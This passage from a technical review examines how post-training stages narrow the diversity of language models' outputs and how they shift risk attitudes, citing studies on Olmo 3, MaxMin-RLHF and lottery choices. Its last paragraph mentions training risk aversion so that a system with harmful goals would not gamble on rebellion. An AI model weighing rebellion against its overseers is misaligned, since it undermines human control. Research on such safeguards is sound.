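The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by about as much. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. These modest but statistically significant effects show that a model takes on some of its raters' standards. Because each group had its own model, they do not show which group's standards a model would follow if both groups contributed to the same reward.

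A second experiment comes closer to that question. It compared five ways of combining ratings of the same reply:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Unanimity probably did badly in part because it left so little data. But averaging and majority voting both reduce each reply's ratings to a single one, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Majority voting seems to discard useful information. Because the outcome measured was toxicity, we can't tell whether the models trained on every rating also represented minority raters better.

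Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They pooled the preferences of two artificial groups on a film-review dataset. The majority cared only that the text was positive, and the minority only that it was concise. RLHF with a single reward produced very positive text and ignored conciseness. A short positive review would have satisfied both groups, so the minority lost out even though its preference did not conflict with the majority's.

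### Methods that take groups into account

Several methods try to prevent this, and they disagree about what a fair result is. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and everyone cares equally. If the KL penalty is weak and the starting model favours neither answer, the chance that people get the answer they prefer is:

| Approach | Majority | Minority | Everyone on average |
|---|---|---|---|
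| One pooled reward | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Worst-off group first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shares in proportion to the population | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Reward conditioned on the user | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chakraborty and colleagues put the worst-off group first. Their method starts with several reward models, one for each suspected group of raters. It matches raters to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its own raters and repeats. It then trains a single language model to maximise

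min over groups u of [expected r_u(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The developer does not need to know anyone's age or politics, but does need to know which comparisons came from the same rater, and has to guess the number of groups. Too low a guess merges a small minority into a larger group, where averaging can again hide its preferences. Large groups can also end up much worse off, since the model in the example would still split its answers 50/50 if the minority were 1% of the population. Comparisons also determine only the differences between one group's rewards, so adding a constant to all of that group's rewards fits the data equally well but can change which group counts as worst off.

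Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead aim to give each answer a share proportional to the number of people who prefer it. They point out that when two groups are almost tied, both RLHF and Nash learning can always produce the slightly larger group's answer, so a tiny change in the raters can reverse the result. A proportional model would give each answer about half the time. Anonymous comparisons are enough to work out the shares when there are two answers, but they only set upper limits when there are more. For example, people whose first choice is the 10% allocation prefer it to every alternative, so their share of the population cannot exceed the lowest share of comparisons it wins against any alternative. For the 40/25/35 population of investors, the limits are 40%, 60% and 35%. Scaling them to add up to one gives 30/44/26. This still overstates support for the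 compromise, but 44% is far closer to the true 25% than 98.5% is. Alternatively, the developer can set the shares directly, as in the stance-distribution matching of Dierking and colleagues.

Proportional answers match individual users' preferences less often on average. In the 80/20 example, a random user gets the preferred answer 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the model always answers A. That reduction may be acceptable in a simulation of a population, but it is harder to justify to someone who wants advice and happens to get the wrong answer. Members of the majority get their preferred answer 80% of the time instead of always, and members of the minority still get theirs only 20% of the time.

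The method in the last row of the table avoids the trade-off by giving different people different answers. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a network encodes a user's past comparisons as a vector z, and the reward model scores each reply as r(x, y, z). Training raises the scores of replies the user chose relative to those the user rejected. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), such reward models generally rely on a persistent user identifier or a history of interactions. New users have neither, and people with unusual tastes may not resemble anyone in the training data.

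A reward model may not use the data it has on each user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with another user's and checked which replies the reward models then selected. The score for overlap with the reference texts changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the personalised rewards on that benchmark depended very little on whose data they used.

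Conditioning on groups instead of individuals requires less data from each person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input, and the groups may overlap. With enough data, even at one comparison per person, the policy meets the best possible worst-case distortion bound for every named group at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them during both training and use. The number of comparisons required grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. The guarantee applies to group averages, so a bold investor in a mostly cautious age group may still get the cautious answer.

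## Which training stages reduce variety, and how much of the loss is removed error

Every stage of post-training could narrow a model, but how much variety each one removes has to be measured. One of the first attempts to identify the stage responsible attributed the loss to one that the model had not gone through.

### The dispute over "mode collapse"

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, drew attention to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that often put most of its probability on one answer where a base model would have spread it over many. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it favoured 97. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that attribution after it emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT, rather than using RLHF.

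Researchers at Conjecture later questioned whether RLHF was responsible in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They compared the base model with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. The RLHF model did not show the preference for 97, and across four prompts the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied. They suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks, had kept the RLHF model close to its base. They also acknowledged contrary evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities more concentrated.

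These tests measured the entropy of the next token. One reader objected that a model can vary its words and still end every story with a wedding party, as an earlier model trained to write cheerful text did. The same reader found poems from text-davinci-003 far more alike than poems from text-davinci-002.

Kirk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirk's team trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text with SFT and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. PPO made the summaries more alike in both wording and meaning. This is good evidence that RLHF can remove variety that SFT leaves, but it doesn't show how much SFT had already removed.

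### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested all the stages in one family of models, Olmo 3. Their 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, were the base model, three stages of the Think line, three of the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models. They drew 16 replies to each prompt, across 15 tasks ranging from mathematics and code to stories and contested questions, and measured how much the replies differed. For the Think models, they removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers.

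All the replies were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A lower temperature favours the most probable tokens more strongly, which makes replies more alike. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, and lowering it to 0.6 reduced the model's variety by about 11%. That is small compared with the losses from training, but Karouzos and colleagues report this check only for the base model.

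Their main measure uses sentence embeddings. A separate model converts each reply into a list of numbers e_i, scaled to length one, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The variety of a set of replies is their average cosine distance:

D = 1 − average of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs.

D is 0 if all the replies have the same embedding and 1 if they are unrelated. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different replies. For K replies, it takes the K × K matrix of cosines, divides it by K and finds the eigenvalues μ_i, which add up to one. Then

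V = exp(−Σ μ_i ln μ_i).

If a model writes eight copies of one story and eight copies of an unrelated one, D is 0.53 and V is 2. If it writes 15 copies of one story and a single unrelated one, D is about 0.13 and V is about 1.3. Both measures are computed from the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Averaged over the 15 tasks, D fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. V fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The table shows the change in D at each stage as a percentage of the base model's D.

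| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The SFT stage for Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, rather than the base model. That model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, so the second round of SFT increased variety from 38% of the base level to 62%.

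Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and left out the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to use several teachers with different training. This fits the results of Skobelev and colleagues, who restored a human level of variety by fine-tuning on varied human answers. But the two SFT datasets differ in their tasks and format as well, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

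DPO removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap to Think having little variety left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining variety and only about 11% of Think's. They also suggest that DPO has less difference to act on when both replies in a pair are already close to the model's usual answer. Differences in the preference data may have contributed too, since Instruct's pairs included multi-turn conversations and comparisons that a GPT model had judged.

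How much variety a stage removes seems to depend on its data and on the stages before it. Earlier studies attributed sameness in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward stage, and in reasoning to SFT. Each may have been right about the models it tested. For the same reason, the figures for Olmo 3, which cover one model family at one size, may not apply to other training recipes.

The replies often became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while D fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This resembles the wedding-party problem, and measuring only vocabulary would have shown more variety after training.

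### Contested questions

Losses on contested questions were among the largest. On PRISM, a dataset of prompts on topics where people's values differ, D fell 78%, from 0.41 to 0.09, in both the Think and the Instruct line. Both lines lost at least as much on a set of news articles to summarise, so large losses were not limited to questions about values. On WildBench, the other dataset that Karouzos and colleagues chose to test for a single imposed perspective, D fell 48% in Think and 65% in Instruct.

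A 78% fall in D is hard to translate into a loss of viewpoints, because replies that recommend opposite choices in similar words may have similar embeddings, while replies that recommend the same choice for different reasons may not. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that judges whether one reply contradicts another, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values indicate contradiction. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's replies had become much more alike in meaning but still contradicted one another on balance. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects real differences of stance or mere inconsistency.

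None of these measures shows which views disappeared. If one model stopped giving the cautious investor's answer and another stopped giving the bold investor's, both could have the same D.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning leads every reply to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the Think models had to answer at once. On PRISM, D rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

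They conclude that suppressing the reasoning did not restore variety on any task, but their figures show that it did for summaries. On Reddit posts, D doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. But the summaries got much worse. A GPT judge preferred the Reddit summaries to reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. Their conclusion does hold for contested questions. The narrowness remained when the model answered directly, so it comes from what the model learned in training and not from reasoning first.

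### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

A base model's replies can differ because they express different views, but also because some are wrong, off-topic or unfinished. Lake and colleagues argue that post-training mostly removes poor content and combines much of the rest into one longer answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five replies per question. On the controversial questions, the chat model's replies were about eleven times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.2 for the base model's replies.

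They then asked GPT-4 whether the chat model's reply to each open-ended question covered everything in the base model's replies. Base replies that contained something new were usually unhelpful. Another result also supports the objection. Giving the base model three sample answers, without any training, made its replies more similar to one another. This accounted for about a third of the difference in similarity between the base and chat models on the controversial questions, and over half on the open-ended ones. So part of a base model's variety comes from its uncertainty about what kind of text should follow the prompt.

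The evidence on helpfulness is less convincing. GPT-4 is itself post-trained, so it may give low ratings to blunt replies that take an unusual position, which are the replies at issue here. Gathering several views into one answer keeps the information in them but loses the range of choices.

Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the loss was error on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated D for all 16 replies and again for the correct ones only. The share of the loss that remains among correct replies is

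(fall in D among correct replies) / (fall in D among all replies).

If training had removed only errors, this share would be zero. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions about its format, D fell from 0.349 to 0.154 in the Instruct line, and from 0.333 to 0.155 among correct replies. That gives 0.178/0.195, or 91%. The paper's text gives a share of 83% for this task, and there are similar discrepancies elsewhere:

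| Task | Share stated in the text | Share calculated from the paper's averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

The discrepancy is largest for MBPP, where a separate comparison of program structure supports the higher figure. The average structural distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. It barely changed on HumanEval, but that result is uncertain because the base model solved few of the problems and so provided few correct programs to compare.

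Lake and colleagues are therefore right about HumanEval and largely wrong about IFEval, with mathematics in between. IFEval is probably the closest of the six to a question about decision style, because many different replies count as correct. But a rambling reply can still obey a format instruction, so some of the narrowing on IFEval may come from removing poor text. The loss on PRISM can't be split this way, because its questions have no answer key.

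Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, give another reason to doubt that the lost variety is mostly removed error. The Think model showed 79% less variety than the base model on these questions, but it was no more accurate (9%, compared with 10% for the base model).

Shypula and colleagues measured variety among outputs that are good enough to use. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 loosely specified programming tasks and drew 32 programs for each task. Two working programs counted as different only if they produced different outputs on the same test inputs, and variety among programs that failed to run did not count. By this measure, post-trained models produced more variety than base models, and models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning produced more than those trained with SFT alone.

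When Shypula and colleagues looked only at programs that ran, the order of the post-trained models reversed. Output from the models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning was more repetitive than output from the SFT models. The two results are compatible. Suppose that in 32 attempts each, one model writes ten working programs, nine of them different, and another writes 30, 15 of them different. The second model produces more distinct working programs, even though half of its working programs are repeats.

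They found a similar pattern with 100 story prompts, using a GPT model to judge quality and similarity. Post-trained models wrote stories that were more alike, but they scored higher than base models when the measure multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of both. How much variety survives therefore depends partly on how heavily one weights quality. For the three investors, higher quality makes up for little of the lost variety, because all three allocations are reasonable and a model that stops giving two of them has lost valid answers. Usable answers would increase only on prompts that the base model fails to answer at all.

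### Why RL-Zero keeps its variety

RL-Zero looks like a counterexample to the theory. Under the theory, a smaller KL weight λ should concentrate a model's answers more. The RL-Zero models train with no KL penalty, yet they keep 93% of their variety. The RLVR stages of Think and Instruct also used no KL penalty, and they changed D by only 4 and 5 points, respectively.

Tied rewards explain part of this. When a program gives every correct answer the same score, the objective doesn't favor one over another, even at λ = 0. Results for the RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions fit this explanation well. Its accuracy on IFEval rose from 45% to 60%, and D among its correct replies rose from 0.33 to 0.37.

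But ties don't guarantee that training preserves variety. Sinha and colleagues showed that training can reinforce common correct answers more often than rare ones. RL-Zero training on code raised one model's success rate on HumanEval from 2% to 67%. D was 0.12 among the base model's correct programs and 0.07 among the trained model's, although the two sets were about equally varied in structure. This is only weak evidence of narrowing, because the base model solved so few of the problems.

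A simpler explanation is that most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model and so kept most of its variety. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A GPT judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the judge preferred the general-purpose RL-Zero model's replies to the base model's 77% of the time, and here D fell by half. The number of training steps alone does not explain the result, because two RL-Zero models trained for more steps kept about as much variety as their shorter-trained counterparts, or more.

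The RL-Zero models' apparent advantage in variety is also inflated by their lower quality, because they still make varied errors that Think no longer makes. But errors explain only part of the difference. Among correct GSM8K answers, D was 0.11 to 0.14 for the RL-Zero models and 0.05 for Think.

Longer training without a KL penalty can certainly reduce variety, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. They tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt this is ordinary accuracy, while with 256 it also credits solutions that the model finds only rarely. Averaged over two difficult benchmarks, the results were:

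| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first five passes, but the last 15 reduced pass@256 by as much as the first five had. Chen and colleagues explain that most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. More training on those problems makes the usual solution more dominant without enabling the model to solve any others. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve.

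Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that variety fell even with a KL penalty. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on mathematics and counted the distinct final answers that appeared during training. The models in training gave fewer distinct answers than the starting models did in the same number of samples, even on problems they had not yet solved. Those problems provide no reward signal, so the narrowing must have spread from the problems the models had solved.

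A KL penalty is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing it may help raise the level at which variety settles, but their results barely support this. RL-Zero omits the penalty, but it also skips SFT and DPO, which account for most of the loss in the other two lines. Think recovered only 4 points when it went through RLVR without a penalty after those stages.

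For decision styles, it matters more how much RLVR reduces variety on tasks that a program can't check. In Song and colleagues' models, the loss of variety spread from solved problems to unsolved ones. The six RL-Zero models lost little variety on PRISM's contested questions about values, keeping between 90% and 98% of the base model's variety. But most of them also improved little at mathematics and code, so they are a weak test of how RLVR affects a model that learns a great deal from it.

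## Risk attitudes and strategic choices before and after post-training

Investment choices are easier to interpret than cosine distance, which can show that a model's answers have become more alike but not which answers have disappeared. The choices lie on a scale from investing nothing to investing everything, so researchers can check whether the average has moved, whether the spread has shrunk, and whether an instruction brings back the missing choices.

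### Caution after training on good conduct

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that OpenPipe had prepared for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, one for honesty and one for all three, using fewer than 200 questions in total. The examples they print are about violence, downloading a file and the colour of the sky rather than investing.

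They then asked each model 180 times whether it was a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving investor. They also asked it 100 times how much of a sum it would put into an asset that was equally likely to double the money or lose it all. This gamble has no expected gain, so a risk-averse investor should put in nothing, while a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer any amount. With $100 to invest, the results were as follows (the self-descriptions leave out refusals):

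| Fine-tuned for | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving | Average share invested | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 15% | 4% | 81% | 54% | 33 points |
| Harmlessness | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 4 points |
| Helpfulness | 1% | 99% | 0% | 51% | 7 points |
| Honesty | 33% | 66% | 1% | 49% | 11 points |
| All three | 98% | 2% | 0% | 31% | 25 points |

Training for a single quality mostly narrowed the model's choices. The average fell by only 3 to 5 points, but the standard deviation fell by at least two-thirds. With $10 to invest, the averages fell further, from 70% to about 50%, so the size of the shift relative to the narrowing depends partly on the amount at stake.

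Training for all three qualities mostly shifted the choices towards caution. The average fell by 23 points, while the standard deviation fell by only a quarter. Yet 98% of the self-descriptions used the same label, which would suggest an almost complete loss of variety. A model's description of its own risk attitude is therefore a poor guide to how varied its choices are.

On a more realistic question about dividing money between US shares and Treasury notes, the answers shifted after training but did not narrow. The starting model put an average of 50% into shares, and the model trained for all three qualities put in 35%, with standard deviations of 25 and 26 points. When the question quoted returns from recessions, the average fell from 43% to 4% and the standard deviation from 32 points to 15. The lower average accounts for some of the narrowing, because answers that average 4% cannot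 have a standard deviation above 20 points.

Ouyang and colleagues also told each model that it was "a risk-loving agent" or a risk-averse one. Given $100 to invest, the model trained for all three qualities invested 13% when told to love risk, less than the 31% it invested with no instruction. They conclude that alignment creates a persistent bias towards caution. The caution did persist, but the starting model did not respond strongly to the instructions either, investing 61% when told to love risk and 48% when told to avoid it.

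Training for harmlessness or helpfulness alone made the model easier to steer, though mainly towards caution. These two models invested 1% and 13% when told to avoid risk, but stayed at about 51% when told to love it. But the helpfulness model invested 95% when it had $500 and was told to love risk, so training had not removed its ability to make a bold choice. All these results come from one small model and very little training data, so they show possible effects of such training but don't establish which effects are usual.

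Another test, on company forecasts, is harder to interpret. The models read transcripts of earnings calls and judged whether each firm would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.001 for the model trained for all three qualities, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both counted as zero, so the model may have stopped extracting the firms' plans instead of becoming more cautious.

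### Base and instruction-tuned models on the same questions

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. One test was a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, in which riskier answers earn more points. One question offers a choice between $1,000 for certain, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. Each model took the survey with a neutral prompt, one that encouraged risk-taking and one that encouraged caution.

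They also had each model choose between pairs of lotteries, and then looked for a rule that would predict its choices. A utility function u assigns a value to each payoff. If the risky lottery R pays r_i with probability p_i, its expected utility is

U(R) = Σ p_i u(r_i).

The agent chooses between R and a safer lottery S by the same logistic formula that Gölz and colleagues used for raters, with expected utilities in place of utilities. The agent is cautious if u flattens as payoffs grow, because each extra dollar then adds less value, and seeks risk if u steepens. The researchers tried many families of utility function and recorded how often the best one predicted a model's choices on new lotteries, where guessing would be right about half the time.

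| Model | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Cautious prompt | Gap between bold and cautious | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 | 83% |

With a neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored two to four points lower than their base models, a small shift towards caution. All four scores still fall in the survey's "average" category. Random answers would also land near the middle of the scale, so the base models' scores may not reflect a moderate attitude.

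Instruction tuning made both models more steerable, and the gap between Llama's responses to bold and cautious prompts nearly tripled. If post-training had erased the two styles, one would expect the opposite. The result also complicates the findings of Ouyang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning used a few dozen examples per quality and did not teach a model to follow a wide range of instructions.

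Wang and colleagues interpret the base models' poor fit in the lottery results as a sign of a more complicated decision pattern. Another possible explanation is that a base model mixes the attitudes of the many different writers whose text it predicts. If a third of its choices came from a cautious investor, a third from a balanced one and a third from a bold one, no single utility function would predict them well. In that case, the 94% for instruction-tuned Llama may reflect both a more stable style and a narrower default.

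Wang and colleagues also state that utility functions fit "RLHF-aligned" models poorly. The term apparently refers to a mathematics model and a Llama model trained on the output of a reasoning system. The best functions predicted 74% and 60% of these models' choices, and the gaps between bold and cautious prompts were only 8 and 10 points. The gain in steerability therefore seems to come from learning to follow instructions, not from further training in general.

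### A narrow band among current models

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave the same three tasks to 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks were to fly a drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, decide how urgently a patient needed treatment, and divide money among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

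Two investors may buy different amounts of a volatile asset because one of them minds risk less or because one of them sees less of it. To separate attitude from perception, the researchers asked participants to rate the danger from 0 to 100 as well as to act. They then sorted the actions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. In the drone task, for example, a cautious pilot spends more moves correcting for the wind and fewer pressing forward. For each participant and task, they estimated

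P(decision ≤ k) = σ(θ_k − βx), for k = 1 to 4,

where x is the danger rating divided by 100, θ_k marks the boundary above category k, and β captures how strongly decisions depend on perceived danger. These probabilities give the average decision E(x) at each level of danger, and the risk attitude is the area under that curve:

∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

This score ranges from 1 to 5. A pilot whose average decision falls steadily from 5 in complete safety to 1 in extreme danger scores 3. A pilot whose average decision falls steadily from 3 to 1 scores 2 and is more cautious, even though both see the same danger.

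Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone-piloting task but the most cautious in the other two. Most of these models therefore have something like a stable decision style.

People's scores ran from very cautious to very bold, while the models' scores clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues attribute this clustering to alignment, which they suggest averages many raters' preferences. But they tested no base models, so they cannot tell whether the clustering existed before post-training. They also compare 100 individuals with six model averages. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random span only about half the range that 100 people do, and errors in measuring each person widen the human range further.

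Older chat models varied widely in how much risk they took. When Ouyang and colleagues put their $10 question to 30 models available in late 2023, the average investment ranged from 7% to 100%, with a post-trained chat model at each end. Some of these averages do not reflect a stable style. The chat version of Llama 2 70B, for instance, invested 7% of $10, 50% of $100 and 1% of $500. Even so, post-training alone does not push every developer's model towards the same risk attitude.

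Similar risk attitudes across models don't imply a narrow range within each one. At similar danger ratings, each of the six models picked its most common category in 80% to nearly 100% of trials. That is too consistent for a model meant to represent a population, but normal for one person with a settled attitude. Sun and colleagues measured only default behaviour, so any of these models might still act as a bold pilot if asked.

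### Predicting how people play

In a strategic game, a good choice depends on what the other player does, and people adjust as they learn about each other. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) paired 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers and compared how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in such games. The players divided a sum of money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, or played ten rounds of a simple matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

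For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves. If a model assigned 0.6 to "accept" and 0.2 to "reject", its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6/0.8, or 75%. They correlated these predictions with people's actual choices. For each type of game, they compared a base model with its post-trained counterpart, and the one with the higher correlation won. Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22.

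The ratio counts wins but does not measure their size. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the matrix games. The prompt format did not explain the advantage. Base models won by about five to one whether both models in a pair received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. Instructions did not help the post-trained models much. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player.

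In settings without any history, the result reversed:

| Setting | Wins for base models | Wins for post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Trusting a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Trusting a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
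| Matrix games played for ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues propose that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially acceptable behaviour, so post-training teaches a model how people ought to act. They argue that this helps the model predict single decisions, where people act roughly as they ought to, but hinders it over many rounds, where people bluff, retaliate and return favours. To check this, they calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

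This check supports only part of the explanation, because what people "ought" to do can mean either what game theory prescribes or what raters approve of. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, but raters who value cooperation would presumably approve of cooperating. A model that had learned to predict approved behaviour should therefore move away from the equilibrium in that game. Yet post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium overall, and they also predicted people better in games like the prisoner's dilemma. They seem to have learned textbook game theory, which need not come from raters' approval.

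Another explanation fits the table equally well. Post-trained models may make poorer use of a record of earlier moves, which would put them at a disadvantage from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues correctly point out that a general loss of ability would have hurt post-trained models in one-shot games too, but this does not rule out a specific loss in learning from the prompt. One of their prompt variants removed the dialogue history and might have helped to separate the explanations, but at most five pairs of models gave usable predictions.

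Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-training suppresses the less common behaviour in which people retaliate or bluff. Their measure, correlation, cannot show this because it doesn't depend on how widely predictions spread. Suppose people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts 47%, 50% and 53% has a perfect correlation with those rates, even though its predictions barely vary. The results are good evidence that post-trained models mispredict how people react to one another over several rounds, but they don't establish narrowing.

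In the multi-round games, people played against language models, though they did not know this for certain. Their retaliation and trust were therefore reactions to machines, which further limits what the games can show about human play.

In the last row, which is the most relevant to risk attitudes, post-trained models predicted lottery choices better in 62 of 90 pairs. The models had to predict what share of about 30 people chose each lottery. A model could therefore do well by predicting how the average investor chooses, without representing how cautious and bold investors differ.

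### Installing a chosen risk attitude

A developer could try to correct a model's default risk attitude with examples, further training or direct changes to its internal activity. Wang and colleagues first tested examples, generating lottery choices from a target utility function and putting up to 40 of them in the prompt. Adding more examples did not improve the models' agreement with the target on new lotteries. Although prompts could make a model bolder or more cautious in general, examples could not convey a particular degree of caution.

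Further training worked much better. Wang and colleagues trained six models on six target attitudes, ranging from strong caution to strong risk-seeking. After DPO, the models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new lotteries, and DPO beat SFT in 32 of the 36 cases. The risk-seeking target was no harder to learn than the cautious ones, with agreement of 94% to 98%. Instruction-tuned models learned it as well as base models did, so their earlier post-training had not prevented them from becoming risk-seeking.

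The trained attitude carried over unevenly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, models trained on different targets differed most in financial risk-taking and much less on questions about health, ethics, recreation and social life. A person who is bold with money may be careful about health, but a developer who wants a generally cautious agent would need to train it on more than lottery data.

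Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to install a broader disposition by describing it. Their interest comes from AI safety: a system with harmful goals might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating if it disliked risk enough not to gamble on rebellion. They wanted a specific degree of caution, given by the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar.

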